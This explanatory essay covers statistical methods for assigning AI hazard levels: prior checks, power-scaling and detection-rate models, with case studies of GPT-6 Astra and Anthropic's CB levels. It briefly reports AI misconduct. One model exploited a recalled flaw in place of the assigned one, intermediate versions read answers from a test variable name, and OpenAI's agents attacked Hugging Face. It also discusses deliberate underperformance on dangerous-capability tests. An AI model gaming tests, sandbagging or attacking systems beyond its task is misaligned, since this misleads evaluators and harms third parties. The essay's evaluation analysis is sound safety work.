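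A predictive check cannot validate how a prior divides probability between levels 2 and 3. If one evaluator is 99% sure of level 2 and another is 99% sure of level 3, their simulated tests average 10.0 and 10.8 passes, and individual scores typically vary by about 2 passes either way. So anyone who finds one set of simulations plausible will also accept the other.

### Testing for conflict with the results

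Once the results are in, evaluators can test whether they contradict the prior. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes the question as whether the prior puts all its probability in the tails of the likelihood, on values that explain the data badly. The standard test, by Evans and Moshonov, calculates

p = P(m(T) ≤ m(t))

Here t is the observed number of passes, T is a number of passes simulated from the prior, and m gives the probability of each number under the prior. The result is the chance, under the prior, of a number of passes at least as improbable as the observed one. A small value indicates a conflict between the prior and the data.

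The test should use only the part of the results that affects the likelihood. According to *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016), the best choice is a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that keeps all the information about the unknown quantity. In the four-level example this is the number of passes. Some evaluations are too complicated for anyone to write down the likelihood. A conflict test still works for these if it needs only simulated data, according to *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022).

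Suppose an evaluator gives level 1 a probability of 97% and each of the other levels 1%. If the model passes 11 tasks, the p-value is about 0.03, which is a good reason to reconsider the prior. Another evaluator rules out levels 1 and 4 and is 99% sure of level 2. The p-value would fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05 about 4% of the time if the model is at level 2 and about 5% of the time if it is at level 3, so this evaluator learns almost nothing from a p-value above the cut-off.

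A vague prior also passes the test easily. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) shows that a uniform prior on the probabilities of the possible outcomes always gives a p-value of 1. For example, with a uniform prior on the pass rate, all 21 scores on a 20-task evaluation are equally probable beforehand, so none can be surprising. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns against widening a prior just to remove a conflict, because this biases the analysis.

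That paper's formula for normally distributed data also shows that the test misses moderate errors. If the true value is one prior standard deviation from the prior's centre, the p-value approaches 0.32 as the sample grows, so even unlimited data would not usually lead the test to flag the prior. This is reasonable, since the centre of a good prior is often that far from the truth, but it means the test can only detect priors that made the truth very improbable.

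*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) recommends checking the statistical model before the prior, since a wrong model could also produce surprising results. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) says analysts can draw conclusions if neither check finds a problem. Before doing so for levels 2 and 3, evaluators should ask whether the test could have found a problem.

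### Comparing the prior with the posterior

Another check measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* tests for conflict between the prior and the data by comparing this distance with the distances that data simulated from the prior would produce. An unusually large distance suggests that the prior was wrong.

A very small move from prior to posterior can show that the data contained little information, as with the singularity date in the reanalysis of METR's results. But to tell neighbouring levels apart, evaluators need to check how far the split between those levels moved, not just the whole distribution. If all four levels start at 25% and the model passes 11 tasks, the posterior differs from the prior by about 1 bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Nearly all of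 this comes from ruling out levels 1 and 4, and the change in the split between levels 2 and 3 contributes only 0.002 bits.

Evaluators can estimate how much they will learn from the test before they run it. Starting from even odds, they would need 1 bit of information to be certain which of the two middle levels the model is at. Twenty tasks provide about 0.02 bits on average, so their answer will depend almost entirely on their prior.

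### Power-scaling

Kallioinen and colleagues developed a check that shows whether an answer depends more on the prior or on the data. They raise either the prior or the likelihood to a power α close to 1 to see how much the posterior changes. That component gets more weight when α is above 1 and less when it is below 1. Raising a normal prior to the power α divides its standard deviation by √α, while raising the likelihood to a power is similar to changing the number of independent observations.

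With only two levels, power-scaling raises the prior odds or the likelihood ratio to the power α. An evaluator with prior odds of 3:1 against level 3 would get these results after 11 passes, using powers of 0.5 and 2 to make the effect easy to see:

| Component changed | Probability of level 3 with α = 0.5 | With α = 1 | With α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Likelihood | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

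The answer is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, a pattern that Kallioinen and colleagues associate with weak data. Sensitivity to both might mean that the prior and data conflict, while sensitivity to the likelihood alone would mean that the data dominate.

For continuous quantities, the software reweights draws from the original posterior, so analysts don't have to refit the model. It reports a sensitivity score, with a suggested warning level of 0.05. For a standard normal posterior, that level roughly corresponds to a shift of 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

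In one example, six measurements perfectly separated 100 genuine banknotes from 100 counterfeits. A logistic model then has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. The same happens when an AI model passes every task. All six coefficients were sensitive to the prior, and most were insensitive to the likelihood. Choosing a different prior would not remove the sensitivity to the prior.

Power-scaling can also catch errors that a predictive check misses. Kallioinen and colleagues predicted people's body fat from thirteen measurements and gave every coefficient the same prior, which had seemed reasonable in preliminary predictive checks. Power-scaling revealed a conflict between the prior and the data for wrist circumference, which varies much less between people than the other measurements do. Rescaling the priors changed the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86. The data could correct this prior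 because they were informative about the coefficient.

Power-scaling shows no sensitivity to the prior when an evaluator gives levels 2 and 3 even prior odds, because 1 raised to any power is still 1. Yet changing those odds to 10:1 in favour of level 2 would lower the probability of level 3 from 0.52 to 0.10. Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that power-scaling does not affect flat priors and cannot shift a prior's centre without changing its shape. They expect that problems fitting the model will usually reveal cases where both the prior and the likelihood are uninformative, but with two discrete levels the calculation runs without difficulty.

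They also caution against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the diagnostic's warnings disappear. If experts deliberately chose an informative prior, they may have intended the results to be sensitive to it. A developer could use the diagnostic as an excuse to replace a cautious prior with a more convenient one.

### Trying several priors

Evaluators can see how much the prior affects their estimate by repeating the analysis with substantially different priors. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with four benchmarks in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. On one of them, JailbreakBench, they estimated how many of 100 harmful requests GPT-4o mini would refuse more than 95% of the time. Using at least 100 responses to each request, they put the number at 95.

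They then tested smaller samples with five priors for the refusal rate, ranging from Beta(1, 1), which is uniform, to Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of its probability near 0% and 100%. With an average of five responses per request, the average error in the estimated number differed by 60 to 70 requests between the best and worst priors. On the other three benchmarks, the difference was fewer than five requests.

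The difference was so large on JailbreakBench because a few refusals can barely distinguish one high refusal rate from another. Five refusals in five attempts are only 1.4 times as probable at a refusal rate of 96% as at 90%. After those five refusals, the probability that the true rate is above 95% is 26% under the uniform prior and 89% under Beta(0.1, 0.1). Reporting only one of these probabilities would misrepresent what the test found.

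Expert disagreement can show how wide the range of priors should be. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a survey that regularly asks experts to forecast AI progress. Individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for about half of the total variation in forecasts. If "variation" here means variance, a pooled prior should have a standard deviation about 1.4 times a typical expert's. But even a wide range of priors may exclude the truth if all the experts make the same mistake.

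### Checking the calculation

Simulation-based calibration tests whether the software computes the posterior correctly. Analysts draw a true level from the prior, simulate results for a model at that level, calculate the posterior and repeat. If they simulate 10,000 models with prior odds of 3:1 against level 3, about 27% of those with 11 passes should be at level 3, because that is the posterior probability given 11 passes. For a continuous quantity, they check where the true value ranks among draws from the posterior. Over many simulations, every rank should be equally common.

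This check can reveal programming errors, including an unintended penalty, which would make the software's prior differ from the simulation's. It can't show that the prior is right. With odds of 10:1, about 10% of the simulated models with 11 passes would be at level 3, the software would again give the matching probability, and the check would pass. The check also misses errors shared by the simulation and the analysis, such as treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent.

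### Harder tasks and held-out results

New tasks can correct the prior if models at the two levels have different pass rates on them. Suppose the evaluators write ten harder tasks, on which the pass rate is 0.2 at level 2 and 0.6 at level 3, and the model passes six. This result is about 46 times as probable at level 3 as at level 2. The evaluator with even prior odds, who gave level 3 a probability of 0.52 after the first test, now gives it 0.98. The evaluator with prior odds of 10:1 against level 3 moves from 0.10 to 0.83. They had disagreed by more than 40 percentage points, but both now think level 3 is much more likely.

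The new result also favours the first evaluator's prior by about 4.5 to 1, but one model is not enough to show that the second evaluator's prior was bad. Someone who gives level 3 a probability of 9% expects about one model in eleven to be there. If a quarter of similar models were at level 3, evaluators would need about 28 models with known levels before they could expect the record to favour odds of 3:1 against level 3 over odds of 10:1 by 20 to 1. Developers release few frontier models and rarely establish a past model's level with certainty, so building such a record would take years.

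Setting aside some results and checking how well each prior predicts them can also help analysts choose between priors that make different predictions. In a study of crime in 47 US states, Kallioinen and colleagues compared two priors for how much of the variation in crime their model would explain. Power-scaling suggested that the first prior was influencing the answer. When they left out one state at a time, that prior also predicted worse than the second, by 7.8 on a logarithmic scale. For levels 2 and 3, holding back some of the original 20 tasks would not help, because both priors predict nearly the same results on them.

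### Scoring past forecasts

Evaluators can also check how accurate experts' earlier judgements about AI were. In 2022, a forecasting tournament collected predictions from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known.

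Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given those outcomes 9.7%. Both groups overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon would be captured, so they were not pessimistic about all technology.

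Experts' more recent forecasts may also have been too low. In late 2025, the LEAP survey asked experts to predict the best score any AI model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

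This single result is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader noted in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. A model with a true pass rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five such models would do so in independent attempts is about 22%. A median forecast should also be too low about half the time. The result matters mainly because the error is in the same direction as the errors from 2022.

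The size of the correction this record justifies is uncertain. Suppose the forecasts in the 2022 tournament were roughly normal, and the reported probabilities are the chances forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. The four AI outcomes were then, on average, about 0.75 standard deviations above the domain experts' central forecasts and 1.4 above the superforecasters'. These averages would have a standard error of 0.5 if the four questions were independent. They probably were not, since faster AI progress affected all of them, so the true uncertainty is greater.

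The size of the correction could easily determine whether a developer adds safeguards. The expert's 34% chance that a model was above the threshold would rise to about 63% after a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, and to about 49% after half that shift. The record supports shifting experts' priors upwards and widening them, but not by any precise amount. Evaluators should therefore report the answer with and without the correction. They should also ask whether the experts have already allowed for their past errors, because correcting for them twice would overshoot.

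A correction based on benchmarks may not apply to hazard levels, which also depend on what people can do with a model in the real world. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. That result gives evaluators little reason to trust the best benchmark forecasters more than other forecasters on hazards.

The tournament offers some support for priors based on trends. Neither individual forecasters nor the median forecast beat a simple extrapolation, although the median was much more accurate than most individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that simple methods did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

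Annual surveys can build a forecasting record faster than one large tournament. AI Digest ran surveys for 2025 and 2026, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the first. To make such surveys more useful for safeguards, organisers could ask forecasters for the probability that a named model is at each hazard level, then score the answers once harder tests or real-world use has made the level clear.

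### Publishing the likelihoods

Even after all these checks, readers may reasonably prefer a different prior, so a report should give them enough information to use their own. To calculate a new answer, they need the likelihood of each level. For 11 passes in the four-level example, the evaluators could publish the second column of this table, and a reader could fill in the rest:

| Level | Likelihood of 11 passes in 20 | Reader's prior | Reader's posterior |
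|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000007 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.176 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The likelihoods depend on the pass rates assumed for each level, so the report should give those rates, explain where they came from and say how uncertain they are. It should also give the result of every attempt at every task, so that readers can check for correlation and try another statistical model. If the tasks are too dangerous to publish, evaluators can identify them by number.

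Readers need to know who supplied the prior, what evidence those people had seen and whether they recorded the prior before the test. The report should include each expert's answer as well as the pooled figure, and show how the conclusion changes under other plausible priors. Kallioinen and colleagues note that studies using Bayesian methods seldom report such sensitivity analyses.

When ability is continuous, evaluators often publish draws from the posterior. Readers can apply a different prior by weighting each draw by its density under the new prior divided by its density under the old one. This fails if the new prior puts much of its weight on abilities that had almost none under the old one. For example, after ten passes in ten tasks, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 leaves only about 3% of the draws above an ability of 3, but a reader whose prior has a standard deviation of 10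 should put about 94% of the posterior there. That reader would be relying almost entirely on a few draws, so evaluators should publish the likelihood curve as well.

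## Assigning a hazard level when the tests leave it open

Even if readers can apply their own priors to published likelihoods, the developer still has to assign the model one hazard level, because the model's safeguards depend on it. Developers usually start from the most dangerous thing a model has done in testing. This gives a lower bound, but the true level could be much higher if nobody tested properly for anything worse.

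### The highest level detected

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn this practice into a mathematical model. They place danger on a single scale, order the tests by the level of danger each can detect, and estimate an AI system's level as the highest level detected. The detection rate, r(u), describes how well the tests cover level u. Over a very short stretch of the scale below the system's true level, the chance of a detection is r(u) times the length of the stretch. Multiplying together the chances of detecting nothing in each stretch between d and the true level y gives

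P(highest detected level ≤ d) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from d to y

For example, if the detection rate is 0.1 throughout, the tests have a 61% chance of detecting nothing in the top five units of the system's range.

In the simulations, danger runs from 0 to 10. The table shows the chance that the tests never detect that a system has crossed the threshold, even once its true level has reached 10.

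| Detection rate above level 6 | Threshold | Chance of a miss with a rate of about 2 up to level 6 | Chance of a miss with a rate of about 0.5 up to level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as below level 6 | 5 | Almost 0 | Just under 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | About 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Well above 6 | Over 0.8 | Over 0.8 |

In the second row, the tests around the threshold are as good as in the first, but a miss is more likely because evaluators have fewer chances to notice the crossing later, as the system becomes more dangerous. In the third row, good testing at low levels hardly helps because none of it is above the threshold.

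If evaluators concentrate all their tests above the threshold, they see little of the trend leading up to it, and a crossing may take them by surprise. Bova and colleagues therefore advise them to divide a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

Bova and colleagues do not discuss likelihoods, but their estimate is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the highest detected level is d, their formula implies

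L(y) = r(d) × exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from d to y, if y ≥ d

L(y) = 0 if y < d

The likelihood is zero below d, under the assumption that a system never passes a test above its true level. Above d it never rises, so no level has a higher likelihood than d. If the detection rate above d is 0.1, the result is 0.61 times as probable at a true level five units above d as at d. If the rate is zero, all the levels in the untested range tie with d for the maximum likelihood. A developer that reports d is then choosing the least dangerous of the tied levels.

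Suppose the highest detected level is 4, below the threshold of 5, and the evaluator considered every level from 0 to 10 equally likely before the tests. With a detection rate of 2 above level 4, the tests lower the probability that the system is above the threshold from 50% to 14%. With a rate of 0.1, the probability rises to 79%, because the tests have ruled out the levels below 4 and are only weak evidence against the levels above 5.

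### Doubts about the detection rate

Bova and colleagues assume no false positives to keep the mathematics simple, but acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold in practice. An AI system can pass a test by guessing, by recalling a published answer or by cheating. Taking the highest level detected makes these errors worse, because one false pass is enough to raise the estimate. If there are 20 tests above a system's true level and each has an independent 2% chance of a false pass, the estimate will be too high 33% of the time.

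Bova and colleagues also doubt that anyone can yet measure r for real evaluations. Evaluators usually combine several test suites that don't fit neatly on one scale, and the rate of missed dangers may change as AI systems improve. They call for separate experiments to calibrate each test. These experiments are hardest at the most dangerous levels, because measuring how often a test detects a level requires a system known to be at that level. A system that deliberately underperformed on dangerous tasks would also lower the detection rate, perhaps without evaluators noticing.

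Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on capability. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one type in a cybersecurity benchmark. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Evaluators had no principled way to know that the first score was so far below what the model could do.

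The example also shows that a failed test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a skill, but only if evaluators have good reason to believe that a model with the skill would have passed. Suppose a model without the skill always fails the task. If a model with the skill would pass 5% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the tested model has the skill by 0.95. If it would pass 71% of the time, a failure multiplies those odds by 0.29.

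Barnett and Thiergart accept that this may be possible in principle when the concern is misuse by people. Evaluators then need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model, and they may have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. But those advantages disappear if someone steals the model, and evaluators may never match a well-resourced state. The advantages also don't help much if the concern is a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human managed to draw out.

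### Reading a level off a curve

In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, proposes a rule that depends less on a single pass. Evaluators sort tasks by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty level. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset success rate, such as 10%.

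Requiring a minimum success rate protects against a lucky pass, but the right rate depends on whether attackers can retry. A model that succeeds 5% of the time falls below a 10% threshold, yet an attacker making 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time. A low threshold makes sense where attackers can retry easily, and a higher one where a single failure would expose them.

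With only ten tasks at a difficulty level and one attempt at each, a single pass is enough to reach a 10% threshold. A model with a true success rate of 5% would reach it 40% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 20% would miss it 11% of the time. With 100 independent tasks, these error rates fall to about 3% and 0.2%. A model that succeeds more than 10% of the time on the hardest tasks has reached the highest level the scheme can measure.

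Irregular measures a model's capabilities separately from threat modelling, which identifies the capabilities a given kind of attack requires. Attackers can often carry out an attack in several ways, each needing a different combination of capabilities, and the model poses the risk if it meets the requirements of any one of them. Keeping the two separate is useful because better information about attackers can change the hazard level even if the model's measured capability stays the same.

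However, reducing each capability to a single number before combining them loses information. Suppose an attack has four possible routes, and the model has a 20% probability of being capable enough for each. For any single route, the model is probably not capable enough. But if the four uncertainties are independent, there is a 59% probability that it is capable enough for at least one. In practice the uncertainties would probably be correlated, which would lower that figure, but evaluators still need the individual probabilities to calculate it.

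### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hazard levels often depend on how much a model helps people, which benchmarks don't measure directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

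Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

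The likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. The results are only about 2.4 times as probable if AI access had no effect as they are if it doubled the odds of success. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand would still give the doubling a probability of about 29%.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the posterior is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a doubling is nearly as plausible as no effect, and the probability that the true effect is more than a doubling is about 13%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main comparison.

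Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks. These steps are not independent, though, because the same people had to complete earlier steps before reaching later ones.

Whether a model reaches a hazard level about helping novices depends on how much help the level requires. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make people like these participants five or ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task. It does not settle whether the models reached a level defined by a doubling. OpenAI's High level in biology requires "meaningful assistance" to novices in creating known threats but does not specify a ratio, so people could accept the same trial results and still disagree about whether a model reaches that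 level.

The trial provides almost no evidence about levels that concern experts or new kinds of weapons, since no experts took part and the tasks were standard. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Many participants may not have got the most out of the models: 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Newer models could be more useful even to people with the same skills, so for a model released in late 2026, the trial is mainly a source for the prior.

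### GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity

OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can act before settling on a level. The company had already adopted a similar policy one level lower, at High. After its models' cybersecurity scores rose in late 2025, it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach that level.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August.

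More tests of the same kind would not have settled the question. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The perfect score set no upper bound on Astra's ability, and it may not have been a fair lower bound either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead.

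OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI then assigned Astra the Critical level.

These results are much stronger evidence than the perfect score, because a model at High would probably have failed such tasks. Experts can also check whether an attack works, which makes a false positive less likely. Some judgement was still necessary, because the definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI's expert assessments targeted one browser and one operating system. Inferring that success on these would carry over to many others is reasonable, given how well defended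 both are.

### GPT-6 Astra in biology

The biological evidence was less clear. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether Astra was at the High level, and based the indicative thresholds on how well human experts did. Astra refused to answer some of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated scores that counted every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
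|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Three of the four adjusted scores are above their thresholds. OpenAI concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" be treated as High, and added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. It also suspects that two of the three tests with scores above the threshold, on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, are saturated, and it may stop using them. Without those two, one score would be above its threshold and one below.

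The result on tacit knowledge depends on how the refusals are interpreted, much as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was interpreted. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals on 60 questions. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to know the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Doing the same here would give Astra 86%, so it would be above the threshold under either adjustment. But Astra might have refused the hardest questions, in which case both adjusted scores would be too high.

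The thresholds are also uncertain. For unpublished protocols, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which is close to the third-best score. A different group of 12 could easily have produced a different threshold, although this matters less here because Astra's margin is large.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest on a test where its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the real results, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says thresholds are difficult to set for the other three tests, which are new. It set them provisionally after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, so expert judgement affected the determination even though every test has a numerical score.

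A low score is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the test can detect that capability. OpenAI was retiring an earlier test of protein binding, on which Astra scored 0% and the generally weaker GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. During testing, OpenAI also found that some intermediate versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from a variable name in the test environment. Such a test can understate or overstate a model's capability.

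OpenAI treated unclear evidence as a reason to assign the High level, but it treated scores below the thresholds as a reason not to assign Critical, even though it says in the same document that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. The two decisions could be consistent if OpenAI considered the Critical level very unlikely or the required safeguards very burdensome. It published neither a probability nor a comparison of the downsides, so readers cannot check whether either was the case.

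### Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has assigned levels in a similar way. Its CB-1 level covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and deployed it with the same protections.

Treating a model as CB-1 does not require proof that it has the capability. This approach goes back at least to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model, the company's tests included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 helped enough to require its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it deployed the model with them. Claude Sonnet 5 was less capable than Anthropic's best models, and the company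 judged, with some uncertainty, that it gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

The definition of a level can also change. According to the *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, the CB-2 threshold used to focus on help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. In what it calls a clarification, Anthropic revised the threshold to require that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

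The new wording is more specific, so it is easier to test. But a model that greatly sped up an expert team's work without being able to replace its leading specialists might be at CB-2 under the old wording and below it under the new one, even with the same evaluation results. A developer that changes a definition could avoid this ambiguity by reporting the model's level under both versions for at least one release.

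### When to add safeguards

A developer can make the decision without first settling the level, by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. In the four-level example, suppose that leaving out safeguards at level 3 would cost ten times as much as adding them unnecessarily at level 2. If p is the probability of level 3, the expected cost is 10p without safeguards and 1 − p with them. The developer should add them if

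10p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/11

or about 9%. In general, if a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the developer should act when p is above F / (F + M).

After 11 passes in 20, the likelihood ratio is 1.10, so the probability of level 3 is above 1/11 unless the prior odds against it are more than about 11:1. The three evaluators put those odds at 1:1, 3:1 and 10:1, and should therefore all recommend safeguards even though their priors differ.

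One pass can still change the recommendation of someone whose prior odds are close to the rule's boundary. After 10 passes, the developer should act only if the prior odds against level 3 are at most 9.4:1, so the evaluator with odds of 10:1 would change their recommendation. Assigning the maximum-likelihood level, rather than using this rule, amounts to giving levels 2 and 3 even prior odds and treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Few people would defend both assumptions for a severe hazard.

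People have to judge how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and they may find it hard to say whether it is ten or thirty times as bad. They can instead ask how many times as bad it would have to be to justify safeguards. The table gives the answer after 11 passes.

| Prior odds against level 3 | Probability of level 3 | Add safeguards if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.52 | 0.9 times a false alarm |
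| 3:1 | 0.27 | 2.7 times |
| 10:1 | 0.10 | 9 times |
| 100:1 | 0.01 | 91 times |

A developer with prior odds of 3:1 only has to decide whether a miss would be at least about three times as bad as a false alarm. That is easy if the hazard is a large-scale cyberattack and a false alarm would mean a few weeks' delay. With prior odds of 100:1, a miss would have to be about 100 times as bad, which is much less obvious.

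The same calculation shows when the 20-task test is worth running. If evaluators have already ruled out levels 1 and 4, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the test can change their decision only when their prior odds against level 3 are between about 5:1 and about 18:1. Below that range, they should recommend safeguards after any score from 6 to 14 passes. Above it, they should not recommend safeguards after any of those scores.

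### The costs of precaution

In practice, developers add safeguards only when the probability of a level exceeds some cut-off. If they took "cannot rule out" literally, they would have to add safeguards whenever that probability was above zero, and no finite set of tests could bring it to zero. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and not Critical in cybersecurity, although its tests of that model also gave only a lower bound. If a developer stated its cut-off as a probability, others could check whether it applied the same standard to each model.

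False alarms can delay a model's development and release and disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It also held back some large training runs until 28 August, though partly because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt it, even when it is unrelated to cybersecurity.

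Rating a model too high can also create security risks. People who defend computer networks can use a model like Astra to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, but OpenAI initially gave its advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. If Astra had really been at High, this restriction would have slowed defenders for little benefit. Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should therefore include the attacks that defenders would otherwise have prevented, as well as the developer's lost revenue.

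Safeguards can also make the next evaluation harder to interpret. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's adjusted biology scores mostly to its safety training, because the model refused more questions than its predecessors and each refusal counted as a success. OpenAI avoided this problem in some of its Critical tests by using a version without that training, but a company that does this has to protect a more dangerous version of the model.

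Developers may also weigh the two errors differently from everyone else, because they bear most of the burden of delay while the public would bear most of the harm from a missed hazard. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm but the developer counts only a fifth of that harm, it will use a ratio of 2 and add safeguards only if the probability of level 3 is above 33%. With 11 passes and prior odds of 3:1, the probability is 27%, so the developer would leave out safeguards that are worthwhile for society. An outside body could correct this by setting the ratio, even if the developer still ran the tests.

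The choice is easier when precautions are temporary or partial. Extra monitoring may be worthwhile even if there is only a 1% chance that the model has reached the higher level, while halting development might require a much higher probability. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra before assigning a level, which it did 25 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. A false alarm would therefore have led only to interim restrictions.

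Further tests in that period can be valuable if they separate the two levels. In the example with prior odds of 3:1 and 11 passes, adding safeguards immediately has an expected cost of 0.73 times the cost of a false alarm. The developer could first give the model ten harder tasks, with pass rates of 0.2 at level 2 and 0.6 at level 3. It should then add permanent safeguards only if the model passes four or more. This lowers the expected cost to 0.24 times that of a false alarm, so the harder tasks are worth running if they and the interim precautions together cost less than about half as much as a false alarm. Another 20 of the original tasks would be worth almost nothing, because the developer would drop the safeguards only if the model passed two or fewer, and a level 2 model would do that in about one of every 5,000 such 20-task tests.
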